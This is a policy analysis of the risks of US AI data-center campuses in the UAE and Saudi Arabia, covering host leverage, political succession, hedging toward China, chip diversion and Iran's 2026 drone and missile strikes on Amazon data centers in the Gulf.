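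American dependence on a host country would develop more slowly than a seizure of chips. Brookings argues that a host could gain lasting leverage over American decisions if much of the US AI industry came to rely on data centers there. The host could use that leverage in a diplomatic dispute, and the US would find it hard to escape because moving data centers is expensive. Brookings compares this with the world's reliance on Taiwan for advanced chips, though it considers the same degree of concentration unlikely for AI data centers. The US could also end up making new security commitments to defend the sites. A host might value such a commitment more than the chips, which would give it a reason to keep the Americans there.

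Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare large hosts of AI infrastructure to the members of OPEC, the oil exporters' group. They think that even a single-digit percentage of world supply would be enough to do real harm if a country could credibly take it offline. They estimate that a 100-megawatt data center with Nvidia's Blackwell chips takes in nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity. At that rate, a month-long shutdown of Stargate UAE's full gigawatt would cost about $2 billion in sales. The UAE would lose too, since G42 has paid for the buildings and presumably needs the operators' rent to recover the money.

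In their CSIS commentary, Yacoubian and Zabin call this mutual dependence "asymmetric interdependence". Washington relies on the Gulf to expand AI quickly, and the Gulf states rely on American technology to diversify their economies. They add that a host can set the rules for how people use AI even when American companies supply the systems. Their example is TAMM, a platform that G42, Microsoft and OpenAI built together. Abu Dhabi residents use it to renew licences and arrange health care.

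The US can also lose control of a site gradually, without anyone deciding to take it. Chavez describes an operator that starts with 100,000 licensed chips, then adds a few thousand more, extra cooling and another building. Each step looks minor and complies with the rules, but together they produce a site that US officials have never assessed. This is now more likely in the UAE because there are no licence applications to prompt a review.

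Chavez also sees a risk that Gulf states could gain leverage over American companies. Gulf money helps finance American AI companies, which may avoid positions on human rights or AI governance that would cost them funding. A chip company might even serve a Gulf customer before the US government.

Contracts give the host further influence. In *Tips For US Investors Eyeing Middle East Data Centers*, a lawyer's guide to such deals, Hajjaji (2025) explains that most developers in the region hold long-term rights to use the land instead of owning it. A state investor may have the right to approve important operating decisions. A state-linked partner might also claim state immunity in a dispute with an American company, so Hajjaji advises investors to pay close attention to immunity waivers and the wording of arbitration clauses.

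Microsoft's agreement with G42 provides for financial penalties and arbitration in London, according to Chavez, who found no equivalent agreement for Stargate UAE as of October 2025. Arbitrators could award Microsoft money, but they couldn't make the UAE return a data center.

Pressure of this sort makes more sense than confiscation for a host that wants to keep receiving chips. It can be small, deniable and easy to reverse, and it gives Washington no clear moment to cut off supplies. The case for it still rests on incentives, because a campus that is not known to be running gives the UAE little leverage. None of the later papers that Brookings promised on such threats seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

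### Coups, succession and unrest

These arguments depend on the government that made the deal staying in power. The assessments barely cover how it might lose power or what a successor would do with a campus.

| Assessment | What it fears from the host | What it says about a change of ruler there |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, interviewed by Patel, June 2024 | Theft of weights, seizure, leverage | Fears that AI could protect dictators from coups |
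| Experts in Transformer, late 2024 | Theft, smuggling, access for China | Nothing |
| Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, May 2025 | Pooled chips, diversion | Nothing |
| Just Security, 2025 | Frozen payments, Chinese suppliers, seizure | Nothing; considers a change of party in Washington |
| Hajjaji, July 2025 | Local ownership rules, state partners, state immunity | Nothing |
| Chavez, October 2025 | Host sovereignty over the site, weak oversight | Not among the six areas of uncertainty |
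| CSIS, early 2026 | Host control of standards, AI surveillance | Nothing |
| Phillips-Robins and colleagues, June 2026 | Ties to China, surveillance, a volatile region | Not in the list of Gulf risks |
| Brookings, August 2026 | Legal powers, dependence | Nothing |

These documents readily list other dangers but don't discuss a change of government in the host country. Just Security discusses whether the deals would survive a political change, but only one in the United States, with a new party in control of Congress and the White House. It mentions regional instability only as something that could strain Gulf budgets and shrink the promised investments. Chavez comes a little closer, warning that the United States could be tied to projects it can no longer influence if a host's priorities shift. That could happen under the same ruler, though, and Chavez doesn't mention a new one.

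Other assessments treat the strength of Gulf governments as an advantage or a threat. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that these governments can override political opposition and that Emirati officials can order state utilities to put AI projects first, which helps explain why the UAE builds quickly. The safeguards CNAS proposed also reflect a worry about Gulf states succeeding. In March 2026, during the war, DGA Group expected the region to stay prosperous because of its appeal to investors and the American security presence.

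Some authors fear that AI will make these governments harder to remove. Aschenbrenner told Patel that a dictator with superintelligence could have perfectly loyal security forces and surveillance good enough to find every dissenter, which would end uprisings and coups. Abu Dhabi and Dubai already use AI systems that draw on thousands of cameras and recognise faces, and Yacoubian and Zabin warn in the CSIS commentary that such systems could further restrict dissent. If these fears are justified, the technology in the campuses would make regime change less likely and give the existing rulers more power to misuse it.

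The usual reassurances address distrust of a stable autocracy but not fear of its collapse. A secure government can weigh the gain from seizing chips against years without new ones. A faction fighting for power might not look that far ahead. It might want to use the campus to bargain with Washington, or to keep rivals from getting it. The threat of withholding future chips would deter such a faction less, though the faction would also be less able to run a large cluster.

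A government that seized a data center might not need to run it. Brookings notes that people can carry and smuggle standalone chips such as Nvidia's H100 and H200, while the much larger processors made by the American company Cerebras are harder to steal. If order broke down, whoever held the building could strip it and sell the contents. American officials would then face large-scale smuggling, possibly with no government to hold responsible.

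A contested succession could change control of a campus without violence. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the Emirati president's brother, controls G42, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs Humain. If either man lost his position in his ruling family, a relative with different views could take over the company that builds and owns the data centers. The American operator might keep its contract but have a much less friendly landlord. None of the assessments in the table covers this possibility, though it requires far less upheaval than a revolution.

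The chips' short life offers some protection against a distant crisis. A chip installed in 2026 will be due for replacement by about 2031, so a government that took power in a 2035 coup could not seize it. But a working campus would keep receiving new chips, and those would be at risk of seizure.

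## Could the UAE or Saudi Arabia turn towards China?

A Gulf government could move closer to China without losing power or removing any chips. Analysts who warn about this mean different things. The narrowest is diversion, in which a smuggler ships chips from Abu Dhabi to China or a Chinese company rents them over the internet. Another is hedging, in which the host keeps its American campus and American military protection but also buys Chinese telecoms equipment and holds exercises with Chinese pilots. In a full realignment, the host would make China its main supplier of technology or security, and the American operators would probably lose their sites.

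Evidence for one of these risks is often weak evidence for another. Heavy trade with China can be a sign of hedging, but Australia also trades heavily with China and remains one of the closest American allies. Chips can also be diverted without the host government's knowledge. A single policy can reduce one risk while increasing another. Supplying more American chips would give a Gulf state more reason to stay close to Washington, but it would also leave more chips that could be smuggled. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* argues that the debate about diversion has obscured the chance to tie the Gulf states more firmly to American technology.

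### The case for distrust

*Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025), a Foreign Policy article published days before President Trump's trip to the Gulf in May 2025, warned against unlimited chip sales to the UAE and Saudi Arabia. The main danger it described was diversion, meaning that sensitive American technology could leak to China or that China could use American AI systems in the Gulf to improve its surveillance and armed forces.

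Most of Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy's evidence was about hedging. China was the UAE's largest trading partner outside oil, the two countries' air forces had exercised together in Xinjiang, and diplomats on both sides spoke of a golden age. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy also found it revealing that Beijing did not protest when G42 broke with the Chinese telecoms company Huawei in 2023, since China usually objects when a country rejects its technology. Beijing may have stayed silent because it thought the break was superficial, or because it wanted to avoid a quarrel with a valuable trading partner.

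They did not predict a full realignment. They thought China could not make a better offer, so Washington had the leverage to demand more. Under the deal they wanted, American companies could build some data centers with local partners but would keep their largest operations out of the Gulf. In return for chips, the Gulf states would stop investing in China's AI and semiconductor industries.

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy also warned that moving AI infrastructure to the Middle East could make the United States dependent on the region, which would be a problem even if the Gulf never turned to China. They thought this dependence could be as long and destructive as the one on Middle Eastern oil, which the United States had spent half a century trying to end.

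An embargo on compute would be weaker than one on oil. In their CSIS commentary, Yacoubian and Zabin point out that no country can capture the supply of compute at a single point, because it depends on chips, software, energy and data centers from many places. Soliman (2026), in *AI, the Gulf, and the US*, a primer for the Middle East Institute, adds that operators can move work to other data centers. Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar plan 8 to 10 gigawatts of AI capacity between them, spread over many sites. But moving work requires spare chips elsewhere, and Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy described an industry racing to buy every chip it could find. In a shortage like that, the disruption from losing a large campus could last much longer than Soliman suggests.

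In June 2026 the two Carnegie authors, now writing with Teddy Tawil, extended their argument from China to autocracy in general. Phillips-Robins and colleagues worry about hedging and call the Gulf's ties to Beijing uncomfortably close, but much of their case would hold even without those ties. They argue that advanced AI could make autocrats less dependent on skilled workers, who may demand political rights, and on effective armies, which may turn against them. They also think authoritarian governments are more likely to cause a catastrophic AI accident because such governments suppress dissent and discourage people from reporting bad news, as the Soviet Union did before Chernobyl.

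The accident argument applies best to models that G42 or Humain might train themselves. At Stargate UAE, OpenAI would be the developer, and its engineers work under American management. The argument about workers and armies applies more widely, because a ruler could use a finished American model to monitor the population without training a new one.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues still want Washington to work with the Gulf, but as one part of a wider coalition made up mainly of democracies. They doubt that the region could provide enough capacity alone. The Gulf countries together generated just over 800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, compared with about 4,300 in the United States. They also warn that if Washington doesn't lead such a coalition, other countries will make their own arrangements with Beijing or with one another, and they mention a French–Emirati data center venture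 worth more than $30 billion. Supporters of the Gulf deals make almost the same argument about the UAE and Saudi Arabia, but disagree with Phillips-Robins and colleagues about which partners Washington should put first.

### The case for supplying chips

Supporters of the deals also think the Gulf states are hedging, and see American chips as a way to limit the hedging. Egan's *Global Compute and National Security* (CNAS, July 2025) describes the UAE as a close American security partner that has kept strong economic, security and technological relations with China. Egan wanted to anchor the UAE and Saudi Arabia in the American system, with safeguards to keep advanced AI capabilities from reaching China.

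Part of the reason is that Beijing might put pressure on customers who depend on it. When Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of COVID-19 in 2020, China banned Australian rock lobsters, officially because of heavy metals. China had been buying more than 90% of the industry's exports. Egan thinks China could put similar pressure on countries that rely on its AI systems, and deny it more easily by blaming a technical fault.

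The claim that refusing to sell countries chips drives them away is based largely on the reaction to the AI Diffusion Rule. The European Commission, Poland, Israel and India all objected to its limits or signalled that they would. Oracle said a better name for the rule would be an export control framework for the "Advancement of Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent, and SMIC", all Chinese companies. Oracle had a commercial interest in looser rules because it sells cloud services abroad, and it later joined Stargate UAE. Complaints are also weaker evidence than orders for Chinese chips would be.

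Soliman (2025) made the stronger claim in Foreign Policy that July that China would quickly fill the vacuum if Washington turned away from the Gulf out of suspicion. This comes closest to predicting a full realignment, at least in technology. In the 2026 primer, Soliman calls the emerging bargain "compute-for-alignment". A country that has built its AI industry on American standards, security rules and cloud services would find it harder to switch suppliers than a buyer of oil would. Yet Soliman also writes in the primer that the Gulf states have a viable, though longer and more complex, path to their AI goals through Beijing. If that is true, American chips make a turn towards China less attractive but don't rule it out.

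Several other writers share the premise. The American Security Project says that broad export controls ceded influence over the Middle East's AI sector to China. War on the Rocks argues that because Gulf partners are hedging, whichever power moves first will set the standards and create the dependencies. *AI Oases* (Fort and Mulani, 2025) asks how Washington can best use its new partnerships with both countries for its own security and economic goals. According to RUSI's *Silicon Sandstorms*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, dismissed fears about G42's past ties to China as "naïve", though OpenAI is to be the main user of the Abu Dhabi campus. Yaphe's *Building an AI Alliance in the Middle East* is more doubtful, noting that chip sales and data centers do not amount to an alliance.

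G42's break with China is the best evidence that chips can change a Gulf company's behaviour. Chavez reports in his paper on the Gulf deals that G42 removed Huawei equipment, sold its stakes in several Chinese technology companies and promised to check its business partners against a US government list of restricted parties. G42's agreement with Microsoft did not require these steps. Chavez calls them voluntary, but also says geopolitics influenced them.

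The sale of the stakes may have changed little. According to Egan, the investments reportedly went to another fund controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun, who chairs G42. Removing the Huawei equipment is better evidence because it changed the machines that G42's data passes through, which a transfer between funds can't undo.

G42 broke with its Chinese partners while Washington was withholding chips, and the US government approved exports to a Microsoft-run facility in the UAE only afterwards. This timing also supports offering chips on conditions. It gives much less support to supplying them unconditionally, because a company that already has the chips has less reason to make concessions. Chavez shares this concern, warning that without effective oversight the projects could become "technically American, but strategically unaligned". This would look more like hedging than a sudden change of sides.

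### Could China replace American chips?

Both arguments depend on how many advanced chips China can produce. If it can't supply them in large numbers, a Gulf state that Washington turned away would have nowhere else to get them, so refusal would be less likely to drive it towards Beijing. A full realignment would also be less likely, since the host would be giving up its AI ambitions.

In 2025 China was a poor alternative source of AI chips. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy wrote in May that it could not make enough advanced chips for its own companies, let alone export them at scale. In July Egan found that China had yet to show it could manufacture competitive AI chips in volume. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made many of Huawei's best chips, unknowingly supplying more than 2.9 million of them through a shell company.

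The limited supply of Huawei's chips was a bigger obstacle than their quality. The endnotes to Chavez's paper for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) cite research suggesting that Huawei's Ascend 910C reached 60% of the performance of an Nvidia H100 when running trained models. A Gulf customer could compensate by buying more chips, provided that Huawei had enough to sell.

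Newer estimates also suggest that China has few AI chips to export. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put China's output of AI chips at 1–4% of American production in 2025 and expect only 1–2% in 2026. The percentage can fall even while Chinese output grows, because American output is growing faster. If China reached 2% and exported one chip in ten, its exports would equal 0.2% of American production. These figures are estimates of production, not records of sales. Beijing could favour a Gulf customer, but it would have to take scarce chips away from Chinese companies.

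That scarcity makes diversion more likely, because it leaves China eager to buy chips that are already in the Gulf. China's 14% share of the world's advanced AI clusters in 2025 was far more than its own production could explain, so many of the chips must have come from abroad. Egan cites an estimate that smugglers brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024. The shortage also makes China a weak supplier to the Gulf, so on these figures diversion is a more realistic danger than a Gulf state replacing its American chips with Chinese ones.

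A host country could still turn to China for other parts of its AI industry. The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026) reports that Chinese infrastructure and data pipelines in the region are still running, and that cheap open models from China pose a problem for an American strategy built around chips. Anyone can run an open model on their own machines, so a Gulf company could run a Chinese one on Nvidia hardware. The US would keep its influence over the site, but American companies would lose some of the customers promised in the deals.

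China also sells much of the equipment, other than chips, that data centers need. In 香港新闻网's *阿聯酋獲美“芯片分紅”，對海灣格局和中東中企有何影響？* (2026), a Hong Kong news site's interview about the July export rule, Wang Zhen of the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences argued that American data centers in the Gulf would be very expensive to build without Chinese clean energy and power equipment. His point about power equipment is plausible, though a researcher at a Chinese state academy has reason to stress how much the Gulf needs Chinese companies. If he is right, the Gulf states could hedge for a long time, buying chips from the United States and much of the rest from China.

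China could become a more competitive supplier as it spends more on its chip industry. Phillips-Robins and colleagues count more than $150 billion in Chinese support for the industry since 2014, and up to $47.5 billion more from a package announced in 2024. Because AI chips wear out or become outdated within a few years, Gulf governments will have to choose suppliers again around 2030. By then, a Chinese offer might be good enough for them to use as a threat in negotiations, even if they don't accept it.

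### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia hedges more openly than the UAE. China is its largest trading partner and the biggest buyer of its oil, and trade between them rose from $67 billion in 2020 to $107 billion in 2023, according to Egan. Huawei is the kingdom's main supplier for 5G networks and smart cities, while Microsoft, Amazon and Google build data centers there. Egan wrote in 2025 that Riyadh, unlike Abu Dhabi, had not even pretended to cut its technology ties with China.

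Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought Saudi Arabia might be a less reliable partner than the UAE, partly because of its relations with Russia, whose cooperation Riyadh needs to keep oil prices high. Saudi Arabia and Russia grew closer after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Saudi Arabia is also a dialogue partner of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a security group led by China, though this status is looser than membership and doesn't commit it to defend anyone. Russia has no advanced chips to offer, so its influence affects Saudi foreign policy more than who supplies the data centers.

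A second CNAS paper, from September 2025, treated hedging as something Washington would have to accept. CNAS (2025) expected Riyadh to resist being forced into the American technology system because its relationship with Beijing was maturing quickly. CNAS still saw considerable American leverage, because Huawei's chips compared poorly with American ones, and recommended a deal that would deliver chips in phases, with checks along the way.

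Humain has gone further than the Saudi state. The American Security Project reports that, like G42, it has pledged to divest from China to win American trust and investment. Its main project already relies largely on American infrastructure, according to the Atlantic Council's *American AI leadership can open a new chapter for Middle East integration*. But Humain's pledge does not bind the rest of the kingdom. The national phone network could continue to run on Huawei equipment even if Humain used only American technology.

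Saudi buyers still need licences for American chips, so the United States can slow or stop deliveries if Saudi Arabia moves too close to China. Saudi Arabia is less closely aligned with the United States than the UAE is, but it would lose access to American chips sooner if it turned towards China.

### The UAE before the war

The UAE hedged for economic reasons that American protection could not remove. Experts told the Stimson Center that the country had changed a great deal in 10 or 15 years, while the American security role barely had. Washington might keep the sea lanes open, but it could not guarantee long-term economic success on its own. The Gulf monarchies have been American security partners for decades, but Andrew Leber's 2025 work for the Carnegie Endowment also links China's growing influence there to its manufacturing capacity and advanced technology.

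The UAE also seemed to face few consequences for hedging. Middle East Eye's *How the UAE keeps the US close while hedging against it* cited US and Arab officials who said Abu Dhabi was pushing ahead with sensitive projects linked to China with little penalty from Washington. In March 2022, days after the UAE abstained in a UN Security Council vote on Russia's invasion of Ukraine, its ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, said the relationship was facing a "stress test", according to TRENDS MENA's *UAE and US are facing a stress test* (2022). Three years later, the UAE still secured the largest AI agreement in the region.

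The most serious public allegation against G42 is that it gave Huawei flight software technology, which China used to improve its air-to-air missiles. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that US intelligence agencies had collected information in 2022 that suggested this. FDD's *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025), a policy brief from a Washington think tank, argued that AI exports to the Gulf should be slowed in response to the report.

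If the intelligence was right, G42 passed sensitive technology to China while seeking American partners. The alleged transfer predates the break with Huawei, though, and involved software rather than American AI chips. The allegation is a good reason to check what G42 does with the technology it receives, but it doesn't show whether the company's later break with China was genuine.

### What the war changed

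Before the war, the UAE urged Washington not to attack Iran, according to 香港新闻网. It took a harder line after Iranian drones struck its territory, and then joined the fighting. By July 2026 it had carried out dozens of air strikes on Iran, intercepted hundreds of missiles and helped protect oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社 in *阿聯酋配合美打伊朗 獲AI芯片“綠燈”* (2026).

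These actions are stronger evidence of alignment than any statement because they exposed the UAE to retaliation. Abu Dhabi was still pursuing its American plans after the earlier attacks. On 26 August, the UAE Embassy (2026) in Washington announced a trade mission to Philadelphia to promote the UAE's planned $1.4 trillion of investment in the United States. Five days later, the embassy condemned another Iranian attack on the UAE.

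Al Otaiba reassured American companies during the war. On 31 March he told more than 600 people at a briefing that partners who "stuck with us" would see stronger commitments, according to the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *Ambassador Al Otaiba Briefs Business Community on U.A.E. Resilience* (2026). The promise could also apply to a Chinese company that stayed, although his audience was American. In May he described the UAE's system for securing advanced technology as a "gold standard" with active oversight by both governments, according to ANI's *UAE-US AI partnership sets 'global benchmark' for secure tech cooperation* (2026).

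Al Otaiba was less accommodating when Trump suggested that the UAE might need financial help. In April Trump said Washington was considering measures that could include a currency swap, which would have given the UAE access to dollars. Khaleej Times' *UAE ambassador rejects external funding claims, cites Dh7.34 trillion in assets* (2026) reported Al Otaiba's reply that any suggestion of a need for outside backing "misreads the facts". The exchange shows that the UAE doesn't want to look dependent on the US, but not that it is about to leave the alliance.

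Washington rewarded the UAE for its help in the war with the July export rule. The Commerce Department's notice cited the country's "key role", according to Freifeld. The UAE had previously shared a restricted export category with China and Yemen. *Major US boost for UAE* (Ata, 2026) reported that it became the first Arab country in group A:5. The group consists mainly of NATO members and other long-standing allies.

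The new status is imperfect evidence of trust, because financial ties may also have influenced it. Days before Trump's second inauguration, a fund backed by Sheikh Tahnoun invested $500 million in the Trump family's cryptocurrency company for a 49% stake. The White House denies any conflict of interest. Even if the rule did reflect trust, it would only show what American officials thought of the UAE's conduct towards Iran, not towards China.

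The UAE's relations with China show less sign of change. 香港新闻网 reported in July that high-level visits and trade between the two countries continued steadily and that the UAE called China a sincere friend. Wang expected Chinese technology companies to lose some business to American competitors but not to be shut out. The UAE may have moved firmly towards Washington on security while continuing to hedge on trade.

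The design of the UAE's AI industry also favours the United States for now. i24NEWS's *UAE bets on US AI as Gulf emerges as battleground* (2026) reported in September that the UAE aimed to build the infrastructure American companies need, rather than compete directly with them in the most advanced models or chips. It therefore needs American tenants, and turning to China would leave it with large, expensive buildings that few companies could fill.

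The security benefit of the bargain is less certain. *For the Gulf States, Investment in AI Is Partly About U.S. Protection* (2026), published five days before the war began, described Gulf spending on AI as partly a bid for American protection. The Iranian attacks showed that American ties could also make the region's data centers a target. According to Phenomenal World (2026), it was still uncertain in June whether the technology alliance with Washington would bring the Gulf growth or leave it more vulnerable. If Emirati leaders conclude that the campuses attract missiles without improving the country's defense, they will have more reason to seek an understanding with Iran, perhaps with China's help, and they could do so while keeping all their American chips.

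According to the Hong Kong China News Agency (香港中通社), G42 can buy chips freely for at least nine months from July 2026, which runs to about April 2027. If the US government then has to renew the arrangement, it will regain some of the leverage that helped separate G42 from Huawei.

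## Did analysts expect the campuses to be attacked in a war?

A few analysts expected the campuses to be attacked in a war, but most assessments from 2024 and 2025 were mainly about China. The war began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes on Iran, and the next morning Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the UAE. Iran has since struck Amazon sites in Bahrain several times and threatened Stargate UAE, but no known strike has hit an AI campus.

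### Warnings before the war

Sam Winter-Levy and Chris Chivvis warned in the Washington Post that drones made the UAE and Saudi Arabia dangerous places for critical AI data centers, according to Jesse Marks in *What the Iran War Means for Gulf AI Ambitions*. Winter-Levy also co-wrote the May 2025 Foreign Policy article that treated leaks to China as the main danger, so at least one prominent analyst in that debate took physical attack seriously too.

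The Cipher Brief's *Security will be a Critical Aspect of New AI Center*, a column published soon after the Abu Dhabi announcement, described Iran's long record of attacks on the UAE. Most were digital, from nuisance attacks in 2012 to intrusions into critical infrastructure such as the oil and gas industries in 2024. The physical threat came from the Houthis, an Iran-backed movement in Yemen whose drones had led the UAE to tighten security around its Barakah nuclear plant. The column suggested in one sentence that the Houthis might also attack the AI center, but Iran itself later attacked the UAE's data centers. The column gave far more space to espionage and G42's links to China.

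Yacoubian and Zabin wrote at CSIS that Iran and its proxies had attacked pipelines, refineries and oil fields in Gulf partner states in earlier conflicts. They argued that as compute became a comparable economic resource, the same attackers could target data centers, the energy facilities that supply them and the undersea cables that connect them.

Analysts' main precedent was the 2019 drone attack on two Saudi Aramco oil processing plants, which disrupted nearly half of the kingdom's production. Like those plants, an AI campus concentrates value in one place. The other precedent was the cutting of four Red Sea cables in 2024, which disrupted about a quarter of internet traffic between Asia, Europe and the Middle East. The cable cuts are weaker evidence of hostile intent because the Houthis denied responsibility and ships' anchors also damage cables there.

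The CSIS commentary predates the war. It describes the conflict as looming and urges the Trump administration to consider attacks on AI infrastructure among the possible effects of a war with Iran. Accounts of when it appeared differ slightly. An article from the technology publication Rest of World, carried by Scroll.in, dates it to a few weeks before the war, and Forever Wars' *When The War Goes AI, The Data Centers Will Be Targets* puts it on the eve. Marks, writing in the first days of fighting, said it had come out "this week", which could mean before or after 28 February.

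The warning about data centers came true almost at once, but the Aramco comparison was less useful for predicting how long the damage would last. Marks points out that spare capacity and reserves helped Aramco contain and reverse its losses, while Amazon still could not restore its Bahrain region six months after the first strikes. The 2019 attack was also a single event, whereas Iran attacked Bahrain repeatedly.

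### What most of the debate left out

Much of the other pre-war literature covered war only briefly and concentrated on theft, smuggling, seizure and Chinese access to advanced AI. This focus made sense for authors who were advising on export licences, because licence conditions can make smuggling harder but can't prevent a missile attack.

Few authors had asked in print what an Iranian strike would do to the data centers, though the war was not a great surprise. Marks notes that the Gulf governments had made great diplomatic efforts to prevent it.

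Government policy also overlooked physical attacks. The UAE and Qatar joined Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI supply chains that focused on semiconductors and export controls. According to Scroll.in, it did not cover the physical defense of the data centers that would hold the chips. Zabin told Rest of World that the US government and industry had put expansion ahead of protection from physical attack.

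Experts disagree about how much officials had privately considered the danger. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher at King's College London, spoke to many senior officials around the world for a study of critical infrastructure and found that "basically no one" was thinking about these risks systematically (Kahn, 2026, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). Kristian Alexander of the Rabdan Security and Defence Institute in Abu Dhabi, quoted in Forever Wars, thought the strikes only confirmed what was already in every serious threat model.

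Both could be right if security planners had imagined an attack but had little influence on construction. The usual design of data centers fits that explanation. Fences, cameras and controlled entrances keep out people on the ground, but the cooling units and generators are exposed. Winter-Levy told the Financial Times that knocking out some of the chillers could take a data center fully offline.

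### The strikes of March and April 2026

Amazon confirmed the first attacks. Some of Iran's later claims are supported partly by satellite images, and others have no public confirmation.

| Date | Site | What is confirmed | What is claimed or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Two Amazon data centers, UAE | Direct drone hits, confirmed by Amazon | Whether they held military work |
| 1 March | One Amazon data center, Bahrain | Damage from a strike nearby, confirmed by Amazon | Iranian media said it was the intended target |
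| Early March | Microsoft data centers | No damage | Iran claimed an attack; Microsoft had reported no outages |
| 23 March | Amazon's Bahrain region | Disruption from drone activity, confirmed by Amazon | Whether a drone hit a building |
| Early April | Amazon's Bahrain region | A second zone failed and the region went offline | How badly the strike damaged the site |
| 18–24 July | Askar and Zallaq, Bahrain | Damage visible in satellite images | Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main infrastructure |

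The first drones arrived before sunrise on Sunday 1 March, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defense think tank RUSI. Late the next day, Amazon said the strikes had damaged the buildings and cut their power, and that water from firefighting had caused further damage (Fortune, 2026).

The attack disrupted about 60 Amazon services in the region, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. Banks, payment systems, delivery apps and business software had outages.

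Amazon Web Services (AWS) is designed to survive the loss of a data center. It groups its data centers into regions and divides each region into availability zones with separate power and buildings. A customer who keeps copies in two zones should be able to keep operating if one fails. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) explains that the strikes in the Gulf damaged several sites at once, and the usual redundancy failed.

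Within weeks, drone activity had disrupted AWS's Bahrain region again, Amazon told Reuters on 23 March (Bensinger 2026, *Amazon Says AWS's Bahrain Region Disrupted Following Drone Activity*). The company told The National that it was helping customers move to AWS regions elsewhere (*Live updates*, 2026).

In early April, the Financial Times reported that a strike had damaged Amazon's cloud operation in Bahrain. Bahrain's interior ministry said civil defense crews were fighting a fire at a company's facility after an Iranian attack, according to Republic Bharat's *Amazon Bahrain Data Centres Damaged Following Recent Iranian Military Strikes*. Amazon declined to comment on any specific strike, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*. A second zone failed that month, which took the whole cloud region offline.

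RUSI called the March attack the first use of physical force against public cloud infrastructure. Forever Wars disputes this, saying that Iran hit a Microsoft data center in Be'er Sheva during its 12-day war with Israel in 2025. Soliman, writing for the Middle East Institute, says Russia and Ukraine treated data centers as strategic targets from the start of their war. The 2026 strikes may therefore be new mainly in how much they affected an American cloud company. The Ukrainian precedent also makes it harder to argue that attacks on data centers were unforeseeable.

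### Target lists and the threat to Stargate UAE

After the March strikes, the Iranian news agency Tasnim published a list of what the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, considered legitimate targets. RUSI says the list included offices and infrastructure of Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Nvidia. Manara Magazine (2026) counts 30 targets under the label "Enemy Technology Infrastructure", while Responsible Statecraft counts 29.

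Iran had also designated 18 technology companies as targets, according to The New Arab's *Gulf data centres targeted by Iran* (2026). The totals probably differ because one list is of sites and the other is of companies. G42 was one of only two non-American companies Iran named, according to Responsible Statecraft.

The IRGC then threatened a wider group of companies, including Apple, Meta and Intel, and told their employees to leave their workplaces. The early April strike in Bahrain came a day after such a threat. But most of the named companies have had no confirmed damage, so the threats have been a poor guide to which company Iran would hit next. In Dubai, shrapnel from an intercepted weapon caused limited damage to an Oracle building, as Atalan reports.

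In an April video, Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a potential target. The video included a map of the supposed site and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight". Two people familiar with the matter confirmed to Reuters that the campus is near Al Dhafra Air Base, a location that was not publicly known. The base hosts American troops, and Iran has attacked it during the war.

The campus is close enough to the base that it could be hit even if Iran has no interest in AI. A missile aimed at the base could miss and hit the campus, or debris from an interception could fall there. But the air defenses around the base might also protect the campus, so the location doesn't always make an attack more likely to succeed.

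In the spring, an attack on the campus would have destroyed unfinished buildings. Latitude Media noted that the large AI projects announced in 2025 were all still under construction, while the sites Iran struck were existing AWS data centers. The possible loss grows as operators install chips and customers start to rely on the campus.

### The July attacks and the losses since

A ceasefire paused the fighting in April, and the two sides later reached an interim peace deal. By late June, days of strikes and counterstrikes had strained that deal, according to The Straits Times' *Iran, US agree to halt attacks and renew talks* (2026). A 28 June agreement to halt the attacks did not last. In July, President Trump declared the ceasefire over and the United States resumed nightly attacks on Iran.

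On 21 July, the IRGC said it had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with several cruise missiles. CNBC could not verify the claim at the time (Nicol-Schwarz and Lim, 2026, *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*). Iran described the attack as retaliation for an American strike on Darkhovin, a nuclear power plant under construction in southwestern Iran (TechSpot, 2026, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*). Amazon's status page could not confirm or disprove the claim because its Bahrain region had already been offline for months.

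Better evidence followed within days. ICT Business reports that Armed Conflict Location and Event Data, a non-profit conflict monitor, recorded strikes on a data center in Askar on 18 and 21 July and on another in Zallaq on 24 July. European Space Agency Sentinel-2 satellite images showed damage at both. OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show* reports that a Bloomberg Economics analyst found the timing and location consistent with sharper images released through Iranian media, but could not tell how severe the damage was. The evidence supports Iran's claim that it hit the sites, but not its claim that it destroyed them.

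Batelco, Bahrain's main telecoms operator, runs the Askar data center and hosts Amazon's equipment there, but local management did not protect the site from attack. An Emirati landlord might not protect Stargate UAE from attack either, although who owns or runs a building matters a great deal in a dispute over seizure.

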